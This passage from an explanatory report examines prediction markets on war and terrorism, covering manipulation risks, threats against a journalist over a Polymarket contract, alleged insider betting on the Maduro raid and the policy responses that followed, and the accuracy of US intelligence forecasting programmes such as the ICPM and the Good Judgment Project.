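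The typical market in the sample was small, with an average of 27 traders, and many of the questions were about Gaza and Ukraine, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to thinly traded markets on conflicts. It is a poorer guide to rare events, because the $2 limit excluded many markets with prices near 0 or 100. A sudden rise from 2 to 7 percent in the chance of a coup might also look more suspicious than a rise from 45 to 50. Earlier studies found that prices in election markets recovered quickly after attempted manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that it is hard to know where those prices would have gone without the manipulation, a problem they avoid by using untouched markets for comparison.

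An adversary may be able to make a prediction market less useful without trading, by leading people to suspect manipulation. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that decision-makers who suspected manipulation relied too little on market prices and made worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### When manipulators improve the price

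Hanson has long argued that manipulators can make a market more accurate. Suppose traders have good reason to put the chance of a coup at 20 percent, and the plotters bet against it until the price falls to 5 percent. With b at $100, the plotters lose $138.63 if the coup goes ahead. A trader who pushes the price back to 20 percent gains $138.63 if the coup happens and loses $17.19 if it does not. If 20 percent is right, the trader makes about $14 on average, so the plotters' bet in effect pays someone to correct the price.

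Hanson and Oprea (2009) model price manipulation mathematically in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. When other traders do not know which way the manipulator wants to push the price, the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. More uncertainty about that target can even improve accuracy, because it raises the profits of informed traders. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, limits the prediction to markets that use real money and let almost anyone trade.

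The argument also depends on honest traders having enough knowledge and cash to correct a distorted price. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the traders knew that a manipulator might be present and stood to profit from the manipulator's bad trades. But each had only one clue, which was unreliable, and the manipulator had four times as much money as any of them. Caps on bets make this problem worse, because they limit traders who correct a price as well as those who distort it, and a manipulator may evade them by using several accounts.

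The incentive to correct a false price is even weaker for rare events. If the right price is 2 percent and someone pushes it down to 0.5 percent, a trader who corrects it makes only $1.28 on average, and may have to wait months for the money. Few people with real knowledge of a plot would bother. The correction may also come too late to help an agency that has already moved its guards in response to the false price.

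### What terrorism futures could predict

After the Pentagon cancelled PAM, Hanson wrote a paper about the kind of market that the senators had wrongly accused the team of planning. *terrorism futures*, a 2005 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, summarises and criticises it. Hanson thought such markets might reveal something about the methods and targets terrorists would choose. They would not have to name the day and place of an attack, because it might be enough to separate targets with a one-in-a-thousand risk from those with a one-in-a-million risk. The reviewer adds that markets would be much better at broader questions, such as how a change in the Homeland Security budget would affect the harm terrorists do.

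Viscusi doubted that prices would be detailed enough to help. Police who learn that an attack somewhere has become more likely still do not know where to go, so the contracts would have to cover specific targets, such as a particular tunnel in New York. Hanson's one-in-a-thousand standard is a partial answer, because it could help officials decide which tunnels need permanent protection. The reviewer doubted that officials would use even that information well, since politicians often spend security money on local favours.

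Specific contracts are also expensive to run, and a subsidy large enough to make trading worth an expert's time could also reward an attacker. Suppose a target's price is one in a million and a trader knows that its true risk is one in a thousand. With b at $100, correcting the price would earn the trader an average of 59 cents. To raise that to $100, the agency would have to increase the subsidy by setting b at about $16,900. Someone who planned to attack the target could then win up to about $234,000.

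Hanson proposed to limit the danger by reducing traders' anonymity and hiding some prices. The reviewer thought the US government would not allow much more anonymity than that anyway. Hiding prices would be difficult, because the exchange would also have to delay telling traders which trades had gone through and how much money they had left. That might drive honest traders away. It is also unclear how a rule for attacks expected within the next week would apply to contracts that cover a much longer period.

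### The missile report that bettors wanted changed

The best-documented case of a bettor trying to change how a war contract settles began on 10 March 2026, when an Iranian missile hit a wooded area about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, hurting nobody. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported it in a short post. He did not know that the post affected a Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, as he recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026).

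The contract's rules did not count an intercepted missile as a strike, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage. People who had bet on No therefore needed the explosion to have come from an interceptor or from debris. Two men emailed Fabian asking for that correction. He told one that, as far as he knew from the military, the object was a warhead, and that the footage showed hundreds of kilograms of explosives going off. Someone then forged an email in which Fabian appeared to agree to the change, and a copy circulated on social media. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian to make the change.

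Shortly after midnight on 15 March, a man calling himself Haim began sending Fabian threats. Haim said that Fabian was about to cost the bettors $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much to ruin him. He also offered money. Other messages described Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and siblings, and one gave him ninety minutes to change the report. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report.

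The *Washington Post*, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reviewed the message with the ninety-minute deadline, so Fabian's account is not the only evidence of the threats. NDTV (2026) reported that people bet more than $7 million on the dispute itself and that some stood to win over $1 million. Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and said it would pass their details to the authorities.

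The attempt failed, but it required changing only a few words in a minor news item. A contract that settled according to a published map of the front line would expose the mapmaker to the same pressure. False reports and maps could also mislead the intelligence analysts who read them. Fabian worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

Clearer wording and several independent sources would make a bet's outcome depend less on one person's report. PAM would have relied on a single judge, the Economist Intelligence Unit, making that firm an obvious target for bribery, although few bettors could have won enough to offer it much.

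### Stakes and access

Small stakes are the best protection against attacks and threats, but they also let someone distort the price with little money. Restricting a market to identified officials shuts out most attackers and lets the authorities trace a suspicious trade, as US investigators did with the airline options. It also shuts out many of the people who might correct a false price. The table applies these trade-offs to three kinds of cash market.

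| Design | Attacking to win the bet | Trading to mislead | Tampering with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed market for identified officials, small stakes | Negligible | Possible, for example by an official who wants a particular policy | Possible if traders write the reports that settle the contracts |
| Open market with small stakes, like PAM | Very unlikely, because the prize is tiny | Cheap, especially for rare events | Unlikely, because few bettors have much to gain |
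| Open commercial market with large stakes | Plausible, especially for contracts on dates, but unproven | Expensive in a busy market, cheaper in a thin one | Bettors tried it in March 2026 |

Given PAM's limits, there was little reason to fear that it would pay for terrorism, but good reason to doubt its prices, since a few dozen dollars could move them. On a commercial exchange, it would be reasonable to worry about both attacks and threats. Paying in points would remove the cash reward for an attack, but participants could still enter false forecasts to mislead the agency.

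An agency that closes its own market and watches Polymarket instead still faces these problems. A foreign government can try to move Polymarket's prices, and bettors may threaten the reporters the agency relies on.

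## Can bets expose secret military operations?

An official who bets on a secret makes the price more accurate, which can do more harm than a manipulator's distortion of it. Suppose a contract on a raid sells for 7 cents, and a soldier who helped to plan the raid thinks it has a 90 percent chance of going ahead. If he buys until the price reaches 90 cents, analysts in Washington get an excellent forecast, but the government whose territory his unit is about to enter can see it too.

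### Paying for a secret and publishing it

Under the logarithmic rule, an operator cannot buy the soldier's knowledge without revealing it to everyone who can see the price. A trader who moves the price from p to q, and is right that the chance is q, makes an average profit of

b × (q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)))

The part multiplied by b is a standard measure, from information theory, of how much people learn when their estimate changes from p to q. For the soldier it is 2.08, so with b at $100 he would make about $208 on average. He would make more from the same price movement if b were larger. If he stopped buying earlier, he would reveal less but also earn less. The operator can set how much it pays for the secret and who may see the price, but it cannot pay him for information that the price does not reveal.

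An insider can hide more easily on a commercial exchange, because one person's bets may barely move the price of a busy contract. But Polymarket records trades on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can inspect, and Kalshi publishes its order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell. Foreign intelligence services can study both as easily as Americans can, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*.

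Even a weak signal may be enough to help an adversary. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a raid on any given night, and that new accounts bet heavily before half of all raids but on only 2 percent of other nights. In 10,000 nights there would be 100 raids, 50 of them preceded by heavy betting, and 198 false alarms. Heavy betting would therefore raise the government's estimate of the chance of a raid from 1 percent to about 20 percent (50 in 248). Four in five alarms would be false, but responding could still be worthwhile because doubling the guard for one night takes little effort.

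### The bets on Maduro's capture

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces, with betting on the operation while helping to plan and carry it out. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* describes the allegations.

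Van Dyke began work on the operation around 8 December 2025 and opened a Polymarket account on 26 December. Starting the next day, he made about 13 bets, each on one of four events happening by 31 January: US forces being in Venezuela, the United States invading, Maduro being out of power, or President Trump invoking war powers against the country. Van Dyke staked between $33,000 and $34,000 and made a profit of about $409,881.

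Van Dyke made the bets between 27 December and 2 January, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026). He bet most of the money on the final night, a few hours before the first missiles hit Caracas, according to the Associated Press report *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet* (ABC News, 2026). The press release dates the last bet to 26 January, which must be a mistake, since the raid was long over by then.

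Prosecutors also say Van Dyke tried to hide what he had done. He allegedly sent most of the proceeds to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and then to a new brokerage account. After journalists and social media users pointed out the unusual trading, he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email.

He faces one count each of wire fraud and making an unlawful monetary transaction, and three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs American futures markets. The maximum sentences add up to 60 years, though a judge could impose far less. The CFTC also brought a case, its first for insider trading in event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026).

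Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers have not explicitly conceded that he made the trades but suggest he could have relied on public information. "Our defense is that all of this information was out there," one of them, Mark Geragos, told the court on 1 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*. They may also argue that the military's policy on such betting was unclear. Prosecutors answer that other people's bets are irrelevant unless Van Dyke knew of them and they shaped his view of what the rules allowed.

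The defence also sought dismissal on the ground that the Polymarket contracts are not swaps, a type of financial contract that the Commodity Exchange Act covers. The attempt failed, but the question remains open for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, and opening statements were due the next day (Fisher, 2026, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*). This is the first insider trading trial over a prediction market, and it should take less than two weeks.

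A verdict will not settle whether the bets put the raid at risk. The Justice Department does not allege that Venezuelan officials noticed them, and the raid succeeded. If the charges are true, the case would show that a person with secret knowledge will bet on it, but not that an enemy has ever learned anything from such a bet. The bets would still be a serious breach, because Van Dyke had signed agreements never to reveal secrets "by writing, words, conduct, or otherwise", and a large purchase on a public ledger is conduct that other people can see.

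### Suspicious bets on Iran

In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors similarly charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on Israeli operations.

Other well-timed bets have no named culprit. *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (Oyer, 2026) reports that more than a dozen accounts collected over $600,000 in June 2025 by betting on a surprise attack on Iran hours before it happened. In April 2026 seven accounts made $1.4 million by betting that a ceasefire between the United States and Iran was hours away. The Associated Press reported that a group of new accounts made hundreds of thousands of dollars on the same ceasefire. The two figures may differ because they cover different accounts.

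These bets are weaker evidence than an indictment. A trade that looks like foreknowledge can have an innocent explanation, as the 9/11 Commission found with airline options. And when thousands of people guess the date of a war, a few will be right. New accounts that bet large sums on one outcome hours before it happens are harder to explain by luck. But no public evidence connects White House officials to the trades, according to NewsChannel 5's *White House warns staff against insider trading on prediction markets*.

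If a group of accounts has bet correctly on one attack, an adversary's intelligence service can watch those accounts before the next one without knowing who placed the bets, whereas a criminal investigator has to prove that a particular official was behind the accounts.

### The October 2026 directive

On 20 October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a one-page memo forbidding troops to use nonpublic information to bet on prediction markets. Its warnings also cover intelligence professionals and the department's other civilian employees. The ban applies to both classified and unclassified information, so a clerk who knows from an unclassified staff schedule that a unit is about to deploy may not bet on it. Offenders may face administrative punishment or criminal charges under military or federal law.

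Hegseth gave two reasons for the warning. The first was that enemies watch these markets, so a service member who bets on a military outcome will "create a signal". Stassis (2026), in *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information*, summarises the warning as saying that foreign intelligence services can use the bets to anticipate American movements, targets and timing. The second reason was that money can distort judgement, because a logistician who has bet on the date of a strike has a financial interest in that date.

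Both reasons support a stricter rule than the one Hegseth made. A soldier who bets on a strike after reading about it in a newspaper has used only public information, but he still has a financial stake in when it happens, and a foreign intelligence service that has identified his account cannot tell what he knew. In a letter in May, sixteen members of the House of Representatives had urged Hegseth to stop all military and civilian personnel from betting on any national security topic (Rep. Vasquez's office, 2026). A complete ban would also be easier to enforce, since investigators would not have to prove what a soldier knew when he placed a bet.

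The directive came more than nine months after the Maduro bets, so it cannot show how Van Dyke understood the rules at the time. It also does not bind White House staff, members of Congress or allied officers, any of whom may know about an operation in advance.

### Bills and regulations

On 24 March 2026 the White House had warned its staff that it is a crime to trade these contracts on nonpublic information. Officials described the warning as preemptive. The same day, Polymarket and Kalshi announced tighter rules against betting on stolen confidential information or on outcomes the bettor can influence, according to InvestmentNews' *White House told staffers not to bet on Iran war*. Civilian departments followed, including the Department of Agriculture, whose June memo *Restrictions on Employee Trades in Prediction Markets* (2026) told employees to avoid trading on inside information and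 to protect the department's nonpublic information from disclosure.

Some members of Congress want to ban the contracts for everyone, while others want to ban only betting by insiders. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill in March to ban contracts on war, assassination, terrorism, elections and general government activities. Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Andy Kim proposed banning bets on war or military action. The House Armed Services Committee took the narrower approach with a provision in the annual defence bill, described in SamSearch's *House Panel Moves to Ban Insider Betting for DoD Personnel*.

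| Measure | What it would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's House bill | Anyone betting on war, elections and other listed subjects | Introduced in March 2026, not law by mid-June |
| Blumenthal and Kim's Senate bill | Anyone betting on war or military action | Introduced in 2026, not law by mid-June |
| House Armed Services provision | Defence personnel betting on nonpublic information | In the committee's version of the 2026 defence bill |
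| Hegseth's directive | Defence personnel betting on nonpublic information | Issued on 20 October 2026 |
| CFTC rule | Most contracts on American exchanges that settle on war, terrorism or assassination, after a review of each | Approved on 4 December 2026, not yet in effect |

French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, opposes the bills. In May he argued that existing regulators and regulations are sufficient, and that lawmakers lack a basic understanding of current law. The Van Dyke prosecution gives him some support, since the government brought it under existing laws. If the defence wins on the question of swaps, Hill's position will be much weaker.

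The CFTC justified its June proposal partly by citing "extraordinary information leakage risks", but the rule will not stop war bets on platforms outside its authority, such as Polymarket's international one.

### Would insider bets warn civilians?

Some people welcome insider trading. Thomas Peterffy, founder of the brokerage firm Interactive Brokers, has suggested that society would be better off without rules against it, according to Securities Docket's *White House Warns Staff Not to Use Nonpublic Information for Financial Benefit*. The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* notes that money draws out good information. The people planning an attack have the best information about it, and if their bets push up the market price of an attack, families in the target city can leave.

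The argument is most persuasive when an army is preparing to invade a neighbour. An officer who bets on the invasion a month ahead might give thousands of people time to escape, and the leak would mainly harm the aggressor. Someone who cares about those people has little reason to want the invasion kept secret.

If the charges are true, the Maduro bets gave no such warning. Van Dyke's profit was about twelve times his stake, so he paid on average 7 or 8 cents for each dollar he collected. If the price had already been 80 cents, the same bets would have returned only 25 percent. He could make so much because prices were still low, and anyone in Caracas who relied on them would have thought the events unlikely. An insider who wants to profit has good reason to buy late and quietly, so his bets are unlikely to provide the early, obvious signal that a useful warning requires.

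A late warning also helps soldiers more than civilians. The contracts that Van Dyke allegedly bought ran to the end of January and named no target, so a resident of Caracas who noticed the buying that night would not have known where to go. Maduro's guards would have needed only to move him to another house. A failed raid would have harmed the American troops, including Van Dyke's own comrades, and perhaps neighbours caught in a longer fight.

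In April 2026 Polymarket let people bet on the rescue of American airmen shot down over Iran, as POGO's *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk* and the House members' letter describe. If a member of the rescue team had bet on Yes, Iranian searchers could have learned that help was close, and no civilian needed that warning. An insider's bet on a ceasefire does less damage because it is less likely to get anyone killed, but it may weaken a negotiator whose opponent can see that a deal is near.

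Washington already knew about its own raid, so a more accurate price could inform only other people. An American agency would benefit from a foreign officer's bet on a foreign attack, just as foreign services would benefit from Van Dyke's. The case for insider betting is therefore strong for people who may be invaded but weak for a government that wants to forecast others' actions while hiding its own.

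Prices would still be useful if insiders were excluded. Lawfare cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found fewer than 2,000 Polymarket accounts made 67 percent of all profits. Some of the winners may have had secret information, but others probably knew a subject well or followed the news more closely than everyone else. An operator that kept officials out would lose accuracy mainly on questions whose answers are secret.

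### Which designs leak

An open market with large cash stakes gives an insider a motive to bet on a secret operation and people to bet against. The price, the size and timing of the trades, and the account's history can then reveal the secret. Heavy trading hides some of these signs, and monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $1.8 billion in April 2025 to $23.8 billion in April 2026.

Smaller stakes weaken the motive to bet on secret information but can make each bet more revealing. In PAM's contracts on US military activity, with the liquidity parameter b set at $100, a single $30 bet would have moved a price from 7 percent to 31 percent. An officer would be unlikely to risk prison for such small winnings, but a careless one could have revealed more with $30 than with thousands of dollars on a busy exchange.

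An open market that uses points instead of money removes the cash motive. A participant who wants a good score can still reveal a secret, perhaps without thinking of it as a leak, through a forecast or a comment explaining it. Officials can be careless in any public discussion, but here an official who leaves out what he knows will score worse. A rule against forecasting on subjects that people handle at work would be a small burden, because they would give up only points.

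Classified internal markets, such as the Intelligence Community Prediction Market that the United States ran during the 2010s, show prices only to people with security clearances. A secret can still spread too far inside such a market, because many users with clearances don't need to know about a given operation. If a planner pushes a contract on a raid up to 90 cents, every user, including any spy, learns that something is about to happen. A sharp price move in a contract on a foreign government's plans might also reveal that the agency has a new source there.

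| Design | Insider's motive | How the secret escapes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market, large cash stakes | Large winnings | Price, size and timing of trades, account history | Anyone |
| Open market, points only | A better score | Forecasts and comments | Anyone |
| Classified internal market | A better score, or a small prize | Price | Users with clearances, and any spy among them |

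Operators of these markets can reduce the danger by excluding questions about their own side's operations. A classified market would lose little, since the people in charge already know the plans, but an open exchange would have to give up heavily traded contracts. Even then, an insider could trade oil futures, where there were also suspicious trades during the Iran war. An adversary would learn less from those trades, because the price of oil moves for many reasons and would not identify a particular raid.

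## Forecasting without money: tournaments and a classified market

Ten years after the Pentagon cancelled PAM in 2003, another part of the US government was paying for a market in which volunteers traded on wars. They used play money, so they could not profit from being right. That market and related programmes offer a rough test of how much cash mattered to the public's objections and to accuracy. If people had objected to PAM only because traders could profit, they should have tolerated similar questions without cash, and if accuracy depended on cash, the forecasts should have been worse.

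The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, sponsored two forecasting projects that began in 2010. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) ran on a classified network for government staff. Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) was a tournament in which research teams competed to find the best way to combine many people's probability estimates. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the work on taboo trade-offs, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

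### Questions about war, without the outcry

The Good Judgment Project operated openly. In late 2013 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then on a fellowship at the Pentagon, used *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3* to invite readers of a political science blog to join. *The Economist* had just published an article about the project by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

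*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) lists 113 questions from that season. Volunteers estimated how likely it was that Syria would attack Israel before the end of 2013, that Chinese and Japanese forces would have a lethal confrontation, that Russian troops would enter Kharkiv or Donetsk, and that someone would capture or incapacitate the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. Another question, which came close to the example that had caused so much offence in 2003, was whether French or Swiss investigators would find raised levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of Yasser Arafat.

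Some of the volunteers stated probabilities, while others used play money to trade contracts on these events at prices from $0 to $100. The second group did much of what PAM's traders would have done, but the published histories of the programme mention no public protest. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), written for Perry World House, lists fourteen government forecasting programmes since 1994 and mentions a public controversy over only one of them, PAM.

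This is evidence that cash mattered, but the Good Judgment Project was also harder to attack than PAM for other reasons. University researchers ran the tournament, so it looked like an experiment rather than a government casino. None of the 113 questions asked how many American soldiers would die, the subject of the PAM contract that informed critics had most reason to oppose. And in 2003, senators were already fighting the office that ran PAM over surveillance.

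Some money was still involved. Volunteers who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first year and $250 after that, whether or not they were right. In 2018 IARPA went further with its Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge, which offered prizes for the most accurate methods of predicting world events. The histories again record no outcry, although few people may have heard of the challenge.

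### From volunteers' estimates to one forecast

Atanasov and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, report that the Good Judgment Project recruited forecasters through professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations, email lists and word of mouth. Applicants needed a university degree. They spent about two hours on tests of reasoning and political knowledge and about an hour on online training, which taught them to guard against common biases and to start from base rates. More than 80 percent were men.

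The tournament ran for four seasons of about nine months, and 482 questions had clear outcomes. A typical question stayed open for 82 days, and forecasters could change their estimates as often as they liked. Some worked alone, some in teams and some in a play-money market. Team members could share information and arguments, but each submitted a separate estimate and they did not have to agree.

At the end of each season, the project invited the top 2 percent of each group to become "superforecasters". In the fourth season, 139 superforecasters worked in ten teams and 122 traded in a market of their own.

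To turn the estimates of a team poll into one probability, the project's formula made three adjustments to a simple average:

- It dropped old forecasts. For ordinary teams in the last season, it used only the most recent fifth.
- It gave more weight to people with good records. The most accurate member of the ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as a typical one.
- It pushed the average away from 50 percent, a step called extremizing.

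Extremizing looks like a trick, but there is a reason for it. Suppose two forecasters both begin at 50 percent, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises the chance of a coup to 70 percent. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 and 7 to 3 again, and arrive at 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. The average of the two forecasts is still 70. The project's formula moves an average p to

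pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number that the researchers chose from earlier seasons' results. With a at 2, an average of 70 percent becomes 84, as it should in the example. In practice forecasters share much of their evidence, so the right correction is smaller. For ordinary teams in the last season a was 1.5, which turns 70 percent into 78, and for elite teams it was 1.32, which gives 75.

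### Did accuracy suffer?

The fourth season allows the broadest comparison because both ordinary and elite forecasters worked in polls and in markets. The table shows the halved Brier scores for 136 questions.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Play-money market | 0.108 (404 people) | 0.087 (122 people) |
| Team prediction poll | 0.102 (430 people) | 0.078 (139 people) |

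A forecaster who gave 72 percent to the right answer on every yes/no question would score 0.078, and one who gave it 67 percent about 0.108. The elite crowds beat the ordinary ones by about a fifth, though they were less than a third as large. A plain average of the elite teams' forecasts was more accurate than the full formula applied to the ordinary teams. Choosing good forecasters therefore mattered more than using a clever method to combine their forecasts.

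The polls scored slightly better than the markets, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is fair for ordinary forecasters, whom the project assigned to a format at random. It is less so for the elite forecasters, because many of them had chosen their format or stayed in the one they knew.

A market's accuracy depends on its design. In the third season the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to an ordinary exchange or to a market with an automated market maker. The market maker produced more accurate prices, especially on questions that attracted few traders, as Hanson had intended.

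Dana and colleagues made a closer comparison by getting prices and stated beliefs from the same people. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a play-money exchange and asked them to state the probability of the event each time they placed an order. A simple average of these probabilities had a halved Brier score of 0.142, worse than the market's 0.114. Using only the most recent fifth of them lowered the score to 0.125, weighting people by their records lowered it to 0.109, and extremizing (moving the average closer to 0 or 1) lowered it to 0.105.

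The final difference in accuracy between the combined beliefs and the market price was again small enough to be chance. But the average of the two was more accurate than the price alone on 85 percent of the questions, which is too consistent to be chance, so the traders knew things that their trades had not conveyed. Prices did best just before a question closed, while stated beliefs did best when an event was months away, which makes stated beliefs more useful to an agency that wants early warning.

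These experiments compare trading with simply asking people for forecasts. They do not test whether cash improves forecasts, because nobody in either format earned more by being right. On that question, both research teams cite a 2004 study by Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, in which a play-money market forecast American football results as well as a real-money one. Football fans and bettors read the same abundant statistics, but in a war a few people may hold decisive secrets, and cash could draw those people in. The football result is therefore weak evidence about whether cash would help forecast something like a particular raid. On ordinary questions about treaties, elections and clashes, volunteers without cash forecast well.

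Dana and colleagues also caution that their unpaid volunteers were keen, highly educated and had no reason to misstate their beliefs. An analyst whose office has already told the White House that a regime is stable may have such a reason, even when the only reward is a score.

### A classified market that traded in points

The ICPM brought the method inside government. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), it worked like other prediction markets but used points instead of money "to avoid potential conflicts of interest". Participation was voluntary and limited to people with top-secret clearances, about 4,300 of whom made some 190,000 forecasts.

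Some of the market's questions were about deaths. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) illustrate a typical question with an invented example about whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. A trader who got such a question right gained points and perhaps some standing among colleagues.

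Stastny and Lehner tested whether the market made better forecasts than the intelligence agencies' own reports. They took 41 reports from late 2012 to May 2014, all of which drew on analysts from several agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 questions, nearly all yes/no, which they posted on the ICPM. Some questions were precise. Another 28 kept the reports' vaguer language, and the market's administrators decided how these had turned out.

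Because the reports used words for likelihood, five experienced analysts had to translate them into numbers. For each question a reader went through these steps:

1. Before reading the report, state a personal probability.
2. Read the report and state the probability that it implied.
3. Adjust that figure for events since the report appeared.
4. State a new personal probability.

The researchers compared the second figure with the market's price on the same day. On average, the reports implied a 58 percent chance of what eventually happened, while the market price implied 70 percent.

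The market could respond to news that came after a report, which gave it an advantage. The delay between a report and its question ranged from 13 to 237 days. But the market's lead was smaller after long delays than after short ones, whereas an advantage from fresh news would have grown with the delay. The market also remained ahead when readers adjusted for recent events. Neither source was well calibrated. When the reports implied a chance of around 70 percent, the event happened in 8 of 24 cases, and when the market gave that chance, it happened in 4 of 15.

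### Mandel's objection

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data and argued that the study had not measured the accuracy of the reports. A reader who has just written down a forecast of 60 percent will find it hard to forget that number when asked what a report implies. The readers' own forecasts were strongly correlated with the figures they drew from the reports. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts almost perfectly predicted the accuracy of those figures, so how accurate the reports appeared depended on who had read them.

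Mandel also found that the readers did about as well as the market when they forecast for themselves.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| ICPM price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own, before the report | 0.194 |
| What the reader thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for recent events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own, after the report | 0.150 |

The readers' final forecasts were better than the market's, though the difference could be chance. If analysts working alone can match a market of thousands, the crowd's advantage is in doubt. The readers' first forecasts tied with the market's on the Brier score, but not on the measure Stastny and Lehner prefer, the plain distance between forecast and outcome. On that measure the readers' average error was 0.371 and the market's was 0.302. The Brier score, which Mandel used, is the better measure because plain distance rewards exaggeration.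 Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance will minimise the distance, on average, by forecasting 100 percent.

Mandel's criticism weakens the case for the market, but the reports were still unclear as forecasts. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities that readers inferred from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. These readers were seasoned analysts, and a busy official is unlikely to do better. The reports' analysis did help, however. In 37 cases readers moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the report's conclusion, and in 32 of those they became more accurate, so they must have learned something from the analysis while rejecting the forecast.

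Mandel proposed a cleaner trial in which analysts and the market would answer the same questions, with some analysts using the official words for likelihood and others using numbers. The trial would also have to account for differences in how people take part, since ICPM traders chose their questions and learned their scores, while analysts usually answer what their superiors ask.

Forecasters outside government may have done better than the intelligence community's classified prediction market (ICPM). Ciocca and colleagues report that volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, who had no access to classified information, beat the ICPM by 25 to 30 percent. But that figure comes from a 2015 interview with Tetlock, who led the project and had an interest in the result.

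### Why the agencies let it lapse

Whether good or merely adequate, the ICPM's forecasts reached few people. One person with knowledge of the market told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence assessments cited it while it ran. No interviewee knew of any that used the ACE polls, although the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material.

The immediate reason the ICPM ended was that nobody owned it. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took it over and then gave it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. Funding expired in 2020. Ciocca and colleagues compare this with what Pentagon insiders call the valley of death, where technology is too developed for researchers to keep funding but not developed enough for anyone else to buy.

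Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why no one rescued it, and sorted the answers under five possible obstacles. Sixty percent of interviewees pointed to bureaucratic incentives, 56 percent to a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48 percent to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent said the platforms were hard to use, and 8 percent said the methods were hard to understand. With so few interviews, the differences among the top three could be due to chance.

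Analysts had little to gain from citing the market and something to lose. The market gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts the same standing, and it kept a record of them. When an analyst correctly puts the chance of a coup at 20 percent, the coup will sometimes happen, and a manager who looks only at that case may think the analyst was wrong. The analyst is safer writing "unlikely". One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would fear an accountability system that recorded where they had been inaccurate. Another, a former analyst, had thought the market's users were "people who were bored in the IC" (the intelligence community).

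For managers, the problem was that the market was a shared service and no office had the job of promoting it. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee said. Policymakers had not asked for the market. One interviewee argued that few big decisions depend on whether a chance is 20 or 40 percent, and another thought the platforms made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Friedman's work on rounding had shown that fine distinctions in probability carry information, but not that a minister would act differently because of them.

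Many interviewees thought a powerful sponsor would solve most of this, because analysts would supply the crowd's forecast beside each assessment if a senior official asked to see it. Sixty percent favored requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, but others warned that a rule would turn the exercise into box-ticking.

These findings are opinions about causes from people with first-hand knowledge of the programmes, many of whom the researchers already knew. Ciocca and colleagues also report 25 interviews, but the two studies almost certainly share interviews, so neither independently confirms the other. Horowitz worked on both, and one remark about the value of allies' assumptions and culture appears in both in nearly the same words.

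### Did anyone remember 2003?

The ICPM's designers seem to have learned from PAM, as the market was closed to the public and involved no cash. Mandel points out that it closely resembles the internal market that Looney recommended after PAM's cancellation. DARPA itself had moved away from crowds, and five years after PAM it started the Integrated Conflict Early Warning System, which used automated methods to forecast crises.

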